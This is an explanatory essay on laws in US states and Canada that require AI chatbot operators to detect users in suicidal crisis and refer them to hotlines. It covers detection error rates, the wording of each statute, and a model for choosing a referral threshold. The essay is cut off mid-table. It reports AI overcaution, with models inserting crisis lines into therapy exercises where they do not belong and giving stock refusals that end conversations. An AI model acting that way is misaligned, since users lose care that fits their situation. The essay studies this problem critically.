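# How legal duties to detect and refer users in crisis change AI chatbots

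## What a duty to refer is, and how its effects could be recognised

A duty to refer is a legal obligation on an AI chatbot's operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. The laws apply to companion chatbots, roughly those that can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations, though each statute defines them differently. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Companion chatbots* (2026), reads California's definition as broad enough to include general assistants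 such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

These duties could affect many people. NPR estimated from OpenAI's data in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT alone. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) that developers already build some chatbots to limit their own liability when a user is in crisis, mostly by refusing to engage beyond a stock hotline message. (Several of these researchers work or have worked at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.) A legal duty could push developers further in that direction, or it could lead them to build systems that notice distress and handle it well.

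### From a message to a response

Suppose someone planning the week's meals with a chatbot writes, between two questions about ingredients, that they wish they could go to sleep and not wake up. Clinicians call this passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without an intention to act. It is the lowest level on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. The person may also just be expressing tiredness. The chatbot has a few seconds to respond, and no human is reading the conversation.

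The system first has to detect the remark. The language model that writes the replies may do this, or a separate program may score messages for risk. In a study cited in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In Peart and colleagues' own experiment, four of the six models tested met the standards of mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse arrived in one message, but in only 3–6% when the same cues were scattered through an everyday chat. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" at detection (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025)). But as Peart and colleagues observe, the New York and California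 laws cover expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, which leaves out distress that surfaces indirectly.

The chatbot must then judge how severe the crisis is. Experts working with the American Association of Suicidology separated signs that call for immediate help, such as a threat of suicide, from signs such as hopelessness or disturbed sleep, which call for contact with a mental health professional. This judgement is difficult because a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They add that the strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

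Trained staff also find it hard to judge suicide risk. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the final contact. Some of those judgements may have been correct when they were made. Still, a statute that orders an operator to sort users by severity requires something that clinicians cannot do reliably.

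The referral is the easiest part of the reply to require by law, because one can check whether the hotline number appeared. The rest of the reply is harder to legislate, but a California bill of April 2026, AB 1988, would regulate some of its wording. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require a warning that acknowledges the user's distress in nonjudgmental language. A law can require such wording, but it cannot ensure that the user feels heard.

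Lawmakers have mostly not addressed follow-up. Our meal planner might reply "no thanks" when given the hotline number. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do then, even though refusal is an expected reaction to a crisis referral. AB 1988 would not address refusal either, but after a second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, it would require the chatbot to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

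### Telling the user, or telling someone else

The last possible step is to tell another person about the user, which people often confuse with referral in public debate. A crisis referral tells the user about help outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. It breaches no confidence because nobody else learns anything. In a third-party report, the company itself tells the police, a parent or a named friend about the user.

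Referrals and reports differ most in the harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary referral interrupts someone and may annoy or hurt them, while an unnecessary report can bring police to their door. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crisis that "active rescue", meaning emergency intervention, is fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of violence from law enforcement. Some avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. A helpline may itself call the police when it judges the danger imminent, so a wary user may not see much difference between a referral and a report, even though the operator that supplied the number has disclosed nothing.

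OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is a voluntary form of third-party reporting with several safeguards. The user names an adult in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, OpenAI says, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this contact and encourages the user to reach out first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and no transcript. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no conversation goes to human review unless the user has received this warning. The arrangement protects privacy fairly well, but it covers only people who set it up beforehand, and NPR reported that the setup may prove challenging for someone in crisis.

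A statute can combine a duty to report with a duty to refer. Adam's Law, a California act on child users whose main duties begin in July 2027, applies a stricter rule when the operator finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. In the text that GovBuddy carries as *SB 1119* (2026), the operator must then do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is connected to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a streamlined connection to a crisis line. The first is a report and the second is a referral. An operator can satisfy that provision with the referral alone, without telling anyone, so it would be misleading to count Adam's Law simply as a "reporting law".

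### Alarms, misses and the base rate

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake. A missed case is a user at risk whom the system fails to detect or refer, and a false alarm is a response to someone who is not at risk. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users the system catches, and specificity is the share of other users it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk, which is very low here. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

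Most systems of this kind estimate the probability of risk and act when it passes a set threshold. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the true share of users at risk, then 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk. The table compares two thresholds, using invented error rates. The higher threshold has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while the lower one raises sensitivity to 96% but reduces specificity to 97%.

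| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users detected | 135 | 144 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 12% | about 5% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. Even a detector that correctly clears 99% of the users who are not at risk produces seven false alarms for each correct one, because there are so many of those users. Lowering the threshold finds nine more people at risk but wrongly flags roughly 2,000 others. Many people would accept that trade if flagged users only saw a line of text with a phone number, but few would accept it if the police visited them. The right threshold for a referral can therefore be far too low for a report, and an operator that uses the same threshold for both will almost certainly get one of them wrong.

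Whether a referral is right also depends on whether the target is a suicidal thought, a dangerous state or a death, which have different base rates. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The referral duties in New York and California depend on what the user expresses, regardless of how much danger they are in. Our meal planner may be in no danger at all, and a chatbot that shows the hotline number would still be complying with the statute. A clinician might call the same message unnecessary. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever measured it says which standard they used.

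### What an observer could look for

Much of the debate stems from a worry about defensive design, meaning design choices that reduce the operator's legal exposure and do nothing for the user. Outsiders can rarely tell the motive for a design from a transcript, but they can check how the chatbot behaves. A developer under a duty to refer has broadly three options.

One effect is over-triggering, which is a referral or report that is made when the user is not at risk or that disrupts help already under way. Testers can look for it by sending messages that mention death harmlessly, such as a novelist's plot question or a figure of speech, and counting the crisis notices that come back. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found disruption of treatment in simulated therapy, including prolonged exposure, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory to learn that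 they can survive the distress. Reviewers flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise where they did not belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet for 2. This gap suggests that over-triggering depends on calibration and that developers can avoid much of it.

Avoidance means escaping the duty by refusing the subject, shutting out a group of users or withdrawing a product. Refusals, age rules and discontinued features can be evidence of it as much as conversations can. AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers, whom it directs to expert resources instead. Under Adam's Law, operators could avoid the crisis duties by excluding children, since those duties bind only operators that admit them. Neither fact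 proves a defensive motive, because a company might sincerely and correctly conclude that its product is unsafe for a fourteen-year-old.

A stock hotline message can be either over-triggering or avoidance, which causes some confusion in the literature. The difference depends on whether the user was at risk and whether the conversation continued. The message is over-triggering if the chatbot sends it in response to a harmless idiom, and avoidance if the chatbot sends it to a suicidal user and then refuses to say anything more. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself be harmful.

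Substantive care means responding in a way that fits the severity of the risk, asking about safety and barriers to getting help, and continuing to respond after the user declines a referral. These elements come largely from gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople such as teachers and clergy to ask about suicide and connect people to help. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in mental health, grades replies by similar criteria. Empathetic replies that ignore safety score poorly, while the best replies include a safety check, accurate local crisis lines, a question about a crisis plan and follow-up.

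Counting such elements is more reliable than asking experts whether a reply was good. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context. Nepal and colleagues coded specific behaviours instead, and their automated coder matched a human rater on 90.9% of judgements. Of the first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, 72.6% asked about the user's safety. Of the replies that urged help again after a user had declined it, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. However, nobody has yet tested which of these behaviours leads people to seek help.

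One chatbot can show all three responses. It might interrupt the novelist, refuse the teenager and ask an adult in crisis sensible questions. A single reply can also show both good and bad signs. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, the four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended outside help again. A single safety score per chatbot therefore hides most of what matters here. A count of referrals does too, because it rises with both better detection and over-triggering.

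### Why a change after a law may not be the law's doing

Even a clear change in chatbots' behaviour would not show that a duty to refer caused it, because operators came under several pressures at almost the same time. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI for wrongful death. OpenAI and Meta announced changes for teenage users the next month, as AP reported, and California's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law on 13 October. New York's duty began in November. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major developers about harmful outputs. In January 2026 California's duty began, and Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Press coverage was heavy throughout this period. The first company changes came before either state's duty took effect, though a company may well act early on a bill it expects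 to pass.

Companies also influence the laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. If a company helps shape a statute around what its chatbot already does, the statute will seem to have no effect on that chatbot, however strict the text.

Training is another possible cause. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* attributes the misplaced crisis lines to general safety training, in which developers adjust a model according to human ratings of its replies. Fear of liability may shape that training, but so may a wish to avoid harm, and the transcripts look the same either way. The changes are also not all toward more referral. Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors and found that every newer version was quicker to stop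 recommending outside help after a refusal. They write that their data "cannot show why."

Better comparisons are possible in principle. A researcher could run the same script on the same model version before and after a statute takes effect, or compare chatbots that the statute covers with exempt ones, such as customer-service bots. The second comparison is less useful if both kinds run on the same underlying model, because changes made to comply with the statute could affect both. Comparing users in states with and without a duty would also help, unless the operator ships one version nationwide and both groups see the same behaviour. No study so far has isolated the effect of a duty to refer in any of these ways.

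## What the statutes require, and what they count

The first two laws to take effect, New York's and California's, allow operators to offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for handling users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws differ on how well the protocol has to work.

New York's duty is Article 47 of the General Business Law, in force since 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an archive copy of the full text, forbids anyone to provide an AI companion that lacks a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. The duty to refer begins only when the system detects such an expression. If a reasonably good detector misses our meal planner's remark about not waking up, the operator has arguably complied, because the article requires only reasonable efforts.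 But the article does not define "reasonable", and a court might well find that a detector that catches only explicit statements falls short.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and treats the referral as one part of that protocol. The sentence that sets this requirement contains neither "reasonable efforts" nor the word "detect". Read literally, it requires a referral based on what the user expresses, whether or not the system notices, so a plaintiff could argue that every missed case is a violation. An operator could reply that the law only requires it to maintain a protocol, and that it did so. The wording supports both readings, and the legal consequences of a missed case depend on which one the courts adopt.

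It is also unclear which products the two laws cover. New York's law covers a system only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted may fall outside it. California's definition requires only that a system can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. In July 2025 the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee, analysing a draft of SB 243, contrasted companion chatbots such as Replika with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A year later, as noted above, another Assembly committee read the enacted definition as covering both ChatGPT and Gemini.

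### Who can enforce the duty, and for how much

In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day, paid into a state suicide prevention fund. The article does not base the penalty on the number of users the system failed.

California's SB 243 lets injured people sue. A successful plaintiff recovers legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff must show "injury in fact", meaning a concrete harm. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee gave the example of a chatbot that fails to make a required referral to a user who then suffers a mental health episode. A missing notice that harmed no one would not be enough. The committee expected that actual damages in any viable case would almost certainly exceed $1,000, so that widely quoted figure probably matters little. The law also states that its duties add to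 those under other laws, so an operator that fully complies can still face an ordinary negligence claim.

Georgia's penalties can be much higher. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected. If an operator knowingly ran a defective protocol for ten days and it affected 1,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $100 million in Georgia, compared with $150,000 in New York. The knowledge requirement limits liability considerably, since an operator that sincerely believed its detector worked would have a defence. The attorney general may give first-time violators 30 days to fix a problem, unless the violation involves misconduct related to self-harm.

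None of these three laws prohibits or penalises unnecessary referrals, even if an operator shows the hotline number to many users who are not in crisis.

### How California came to count referrals

From 1 July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online. Earlier drafts of the law would have required operators to report quite different numbers.

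The March 2025 version of the bill, which the California Senate's Judiciary Committee analysed, required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up. It also required regular third-party audits. The committee suggested that the auditors should be independent, and pointed out that the bill did not tell the department receiving the reports what to do with them. By July the draft kept both counts, specified independent auditors and a public summary of their findings, and named the Office of Suicide Prevention as recipient. The enacted law requires neither the counts nor the audits.

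The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had raised a constitutional problem with the counts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court held that the law compelled speech based on its content. Such laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The committee warned that counting users' statements about suicide might raise similar questions, though it thought SB 243 was more limited and the state's interest clearly compelling. The bill's author was willing to narrow the language. A count of the operator's own notices is easier to defend because it records compliance with a duty and doesn't require the company to classify what users said.

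A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce called the notice, reporting and audit requirements too onerous. It objected most specifically to private lawsuits, which it said would punish trivial glitches, and asked that only the attorney general enforce the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed the protocol requirement, arguing that nobody could tell what protocol would be sufficient. The final text dropped the audits but kept the private lawsuits. The constitutional concern could plausibly explain why the counts were dropped, and industry pressure why the audits were, but the committee papers predate the final text, so they can't confirm either explanation.

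### What a count of referrals leaves out

In the invented example of 100,000 users, the higher threshold produces about 1,130 referrals and reaches 135 of the 150 people at risk, while the lower one produces about 3,140 and reaches 144. Lowering the threshold nearly triples the published figure and reaches nine more people. A third operator whose detector flagged 1.13% of users at random would also report about 1,130 referrals, but it would reach roughly two of the 150. A reader of the annual reports could not tell this operator from the one that reached 135.

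The abandoned counts would have helped somewhat. Comparing detections with referrals would show how often a system recognised a crisis and failed to refer the user. The count of conversations in which the chatbot raised suicide would cover a different danger. The Senate's Judiciary Committee quoted a press account of a chatbot that brought up self-harm with an autistic 17-year-old, which a count of referrals would not include. But a count of detections also depends on the detection threshold, and it omits every user the system missed. Estimating missed cases requires testing the system on conversations where the right answer is already known. An independent auditor could have done that, although under the July draft auditors would only have had to verify compliance.

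The enacted count also has smaller defects. It counts notices, not people, so one user who sees the message ten times adds ten to the total. SB 243 does not specify whether the count covers only Californians or all users. The reports may include "only" the items the statute lists, so they cannot give the number of users or conversations. The first reports will cover 2026, when the duty already applied, so they will provide no baseline from before the law. A company might also tune its system to produce a number that looks good to the public.

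Other states have mostly copied the requirement to count referrals, though New York requires no count. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes annual reports in both states that give the number of referrals along with the protocol. The Washington State Legislature listed support for "transparency in suicide prevention efforts" among its aims, but a total number of referrals alone does little to provide that transparency.

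### Different words for the trigger

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that companion bot laws were in effect in New York, California and Hawaii by September 2026. Nine more take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require a protocol for detecting and referring users in crisis, and six of them show the range of these requirements.

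| Law | Trigger | Required act | Standard of care | What operators count | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Detect and refer | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Refer; publish the protocol | Evidence-based measurement | Referrals | Injured people, at least $1,000 per violation |
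| Hawaii, SB 3001 | User prompt regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer | "Reasonable efforts" to refer; evidence-based measurement | Referrals | The state; no private lawsuits |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | User expresses ideation or intent | Refer; intervene further if the user continues | Evidence-based detection; "clinical best practices" for further steps | Referrals | Injured people, at least $1,000 per violation |
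| Georgia, SB 540 | Expressions of "severe harm" or eating-disorder-related self-harm | Refer; escalate repeated or severe signs | "Reasonable methods" | Referrals | Attorney general, up to $10,000 per knowing violation |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | User prompt regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer; escalate repeated or severe signs | Evidence-based measurement | Referrals, with more detail under proposed rules | Attorney general |

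The statutes differ in what triggers the duty to refer. In New York, California and Oregon, it applies only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) refers instead to "user prompts regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm". Read literally, this covers a nurse who asks about the warning signs of suicide, and the operator would have to make reasonable efforts to refer the nurse to a hotline. Hawaii may never enforce the law that way, but a cautious compliance lawyer could advise an operator to build for that reading, and the chatbot would then be designed to refer users who show no sign of crisis.

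Georgia's wording has the opposite weakness. It defines "severe harm" as significant injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Our meal planner mentions a wish not to wake up, but no injury. The protocol must also address "related emotional crises", which might cover the remark, but the clause on identifying users omits that phrase.

Hawaii's trigger appears almost word for word in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of Colorado's act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act*, a federal bill that would also require "reasonable efforts" to refer, uses nearly the same wording. The similarity suggests a common template. Companies may have helped write it, since McQue reports that they help draft state bills, but legislatures often borrow from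 each other, and the overlap alone does not establish who wrote it.

Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, openly told KUNC that the sponsors had worked with technology companies on a bill those companies could reasonably implement (*AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps*, 2026). He also thought companies could follow it in Colorado without changing their operations elsewhere. If they do build a separate Colorado version, researchers will be able to compare states, which a single nationwide product would prevent.

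Crisis services also lobbied. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* credits the organisation with championing Oregon's law. Lines for Life runs YouthLine, a crisis service where trained teenagers answer other teenagers. The act lets a chatbot refer users under 25 to an accredited "youthline" as an alternative to 988. The organisation knows the field well and has an interest in a law that sends users to services like its own.

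The Hawaii and Georgia laws also do not hold a company liable if it only supplies the underlying model and another firm builds the companion product. The legal pressure therefore falls on the app's operator, which may have much less control over how the model responds than the developer that trained it.

### When the user is still in crisis after the referral

Three states require something beyond the first message, and Oregon's provision is the most demanding. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot gives "additional intervention" to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This partly fills the gap that Nepal and colleagues identified, because in such cases an operator can no longer meet its duty just by giving the hotline number. But the clause does not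 apply to a user who declines the referral and stops expressing suicidal thoughts, such as the meal planner who replies "no thanks" and goes back to the shopping list.

The act also leaves "clinical best practices" undefined. Those practices developed for clinicians and crisis workers, who can arrange another appointment or stay on the line, so an operator has to work out which ones can apply to a chatbot. This gives a conscientious developer room to build something good, but it also gives injured users a basis for lawsuits, since a plaintiff's expert can name a practice that the chatbot did not follow.

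Georgia requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators" but doesn't specify to whom or what the operator should escalate. A more insistent automated message might be enough, or the state might expect a human reviewer. Tobey and colleagues list a similar requirement in Colorado's law. The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would define the phrase. Signs would meet the definition if they recur across a user's interactions or if an evidence-based method shows a heightened risk. A system has to remember earlier conversations to detect recurrence across them.

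By contrast, a New York measure written to protect minors limits how chatbots can follow up with users. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), with an effective date of 1 January 2027, bars operators from providing listed "unsafe" companion features unless the user is not a known minor and the operator has used a permitted age-assurance method to establish that. The ban therefore also covers adults whose age the operator has not checked. The measure creates no referral duty and leaves Article 47 in place, but two of the banned features bear on follow-up. One is asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The other is using information about the user's mental health from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier.

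If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that they want to die, the chatbot must refer them under Article 47. Asking about their safety in the same exchange would probably count as a direct response to what they said. On Tuesday they open a new session to ask about homework. A good school counsellor would ask how they were doing, but this measure would apparently bar the chatbot from asking, and the attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. Legislators had a reason for these bans, since a companion that remembers a child's worst moments and keeps returning to them can deepen dependence. But the measure has no exception for safety, so it would remove one of the elements of substantive care for the users who prompted much of this legislation.

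### What "evidence-based" adds

Several laws require operators to use evidence-based methods, though commentators disagree about which ones do. Tobey and colleagues write that Hawaii's is the only law besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, and they cite its clause on "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. They are mistaken, because SB 243 has the same requirement in section 22603(d), and Colorado's act also uses the term, which the state's proposed rules define. The phrase is now common enough to be the main subject of Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

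Readers may overlook California's clause because it comes at the end of the section on annual reports, which suggests that it governs reporting. But the reports required by the enacted law include only a count of referrals, not a measurement of suicidal ideation. The clause makes more sense if it also governs the detection that leads to a referral, because otherwise it would do almost nothing. Even so, SB 243 sets no test for what counts as evidence. Anthropic describes a "multi-layered evidence-based approach" in its published protocol for Claude, but other operators could use the same words for much weaker systems.

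Colorado's proposed definition is more substantive. The method must have been empirically validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The draft's examples include the Columbia scale and the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

Each of those examples works by asking a person set questions and interpreting the answers. Its published accuracy shows how well those answers identify risk, not how well software can infer risk from a stray remark between two questions about ingredients. The draft seems to permit two ways of using such a tool, which would produce very different chatbots. An operator could have the chatbot ask the screening questions once something looks wrong, which would bring it closer to what a trained gatekeeper does. Or the operator could validate its own classifier against one of the established scales, which takes a lot of work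 but can be done without changing the conversation.

### Colorado's attempt to make the count readable

Colorado's act applies from 1 January 2027, and the first annual reports are due on 1 July that year. The state must publish them, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The proposed rules would fix many of the problems with reporting only a count.

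Operators would have to report the total number of conversations alongside the number of referrals. They would also have to use an evidence-based method to measure and report the share of referrals that responded to real suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. This share, called the positive predictive value, is 12% or 5% in the invented example, depending on the threshold. Readers could therefore see that the larger referral total came mostly from false alarms. They could also easily identify the operator with the random detector, because its share would be about 0.15%.

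Missed cases would remain hard to see. From 1,130 referrals and an accuracy of 12%, a reader can work out that about 135 were correct, but not that 150 users were at risk. An operator can also improve its accuracy by raising the threshold and missing more people. The draft addresses missed cases less directly, by requiring operators to describe how they find and measure failures, including failures to detect, and to report whatever efficacy metrics they use, with their values over time. Because each company picks its own metrics, comparing them may be impossible.

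The accuracy figure also has a loophole. If an operator's own classifier qualifies as an evidence-based method, the operator could grade its referrals with the same software that issued them and report accuracy near 100%. The Department could request the underlying records, which the operator would have to produce within 30 days, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

The draft also suggests that a description of the protocol could include the thresholds for human review, the treatment of figurative language, any circumstances in which the system detects risk and offers nothing, and the criteria for contacting police or other third parties. These disclosures would be the most useful for telling defensive design from care. But they are only examples, so an operator could leave some out, and the act lets operators protect trade secrets.

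The Colorado Department of Law published these rules as proposals. In its statement of purpose, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the Department warned that comments might lead to significant changes, and the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October 2026. At least one change looks necessary, because the draft would require a first report by 1 July 2027 covering all of calendar year 2027, which will be only half over by then.

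### Canada and the question of the police

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, goes further than the American laws in the table on third-party reporting. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists crisis intervention among the bill's new duties for chatbot services. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on chatbot operators.

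*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical Epoch Times article, describes the two sections that matter most here. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, has reposted it. Section 51 covers conversations in which a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to harm themselves or others. The company must refer these to "crises intervention services that are appropriate to the situation". Section 58(1) requires a safety plan, filed with a new Digital Safety Commission, that discloses the company's criteria for escalating chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), if it has any.

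The article objects that people will stop discussing mental health, politics or crime with chatbots if they think police may read the exchange, and that nothing in section 51 rules out the RCMP as an "appropriate" service. This concern depends on what it means to refer a conversation. Section 51 creates an ordinary crisis referral, which discloses nothing, if the user receives a phone number, but a third-party report if the company passes the conversation itself to an outside service. The threshold for that report would be one meant for a much milder response.

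The case for the bill starts from the fact that companies already decide when to refer users to police. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed writes that the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia appears to have influenced the text. After the shooting, OpenAI told the government that it was strengthening its criteria for these referrals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which argued for bringing chatbots under online harms law, calls such decisions "entirely internal and opaque" and wants companies to disclose their thresholds for escalation. Disclosure would also help privacy advocates, who can't challenge the thresholds without knowing what they are.

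As the article describes it, section 58(1) does not order anyone to call the police. A company with no criteria could say so. The objection has more force against regulations that may follow. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* also criticizes the bill, for leaving the question of when an AI company should contact police to future regulation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, a supporter quoted in CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026), likewise said the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on how the details are worked out.

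## How a penalty for missed cases moves the threshold for referral

All these laws let the operator decide how likely a crisis must be before its system refers a user. A standard rule from decision theory for choosing this threshold shows what happens when the law penalizes the operator only for missed cases.

### The rule for a single user

Suppose the system estimates that a user is at risk with probability *p*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that it has missed someone, at a cost C_miss. If it refers the user, there is a probability 1 − *p* that it has raised a false alarm, at a cost C_false. Referring is the better choice when

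*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

threshold = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for referral depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should refer anyone whose chance of being at risk is above 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this rule for software that classifies cases. Pauker and Kassirer had already given doctors a version of it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

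In medicine, the harm of missing a case is the harm that treatment would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole harm of the illness. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set the threshold by dividing the treatment's harm by the harm it would prevent, so a treatment that prevents half as much needs a threshold twice as high. They also add a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with those of the illness. By this reasoning, the right threshold for a crisis referral depends on how much good the referral does and how users feel about receiving an unnecessary one.

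Under a law like New York's, an operator faces the same daily fine whether or not a referral would have helped anyone, and an unnecessary referral costs it almost nothing. Elkan considers the extreme case, in which a false alarm costs the decision-maker no more than correctly leaving someone alone, so the best policy is to label everyone positive. Elkan calls such costs unreasonable because a mistake should cost more than a correct decision, but a law that penalises only misses can create them for an operator.

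As an invented example, suppose each unnecessary notice costs the operator one cent in lost use. One missed case in a hundred leads to a $1,000 claim, so each miss has an expected cost of $10. The operator's threshold is then about 0.1%. This is below the 0.15% base rate in OpenAI's estimate, so the system would refer a user even with no information about them.

That threshold could still be right for users if a one-line notice bothers them very little. But the operator counts users' annoyance only when it makes them use the product less, so it would choose the same threshold even if the notice bothered them a great deal.

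The rule also needs an accurate *p*, which detectors can easily get wrong. Developers often test them on collections in which half the messages are crises. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. A score of 90% that is accurate in such a collection corresponds to about 1.3% where 0.15% of users are at risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, write that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. Even without a defensive motive, an operator that skips this correction will refer far more people than it intended to.

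### How many false alarms one more case costs

The error rates in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500 people, are at risk. The operator can make its detector stricter or looser.

| | Stricter | Looser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 97% | |
| At-risk users referred | 1,200 | 1,425 | 225 more |
| Missed cases | 300 | 75 | 225 fewer |
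| False alarms | about 4,993 | 29,955 | about 24,962 more |
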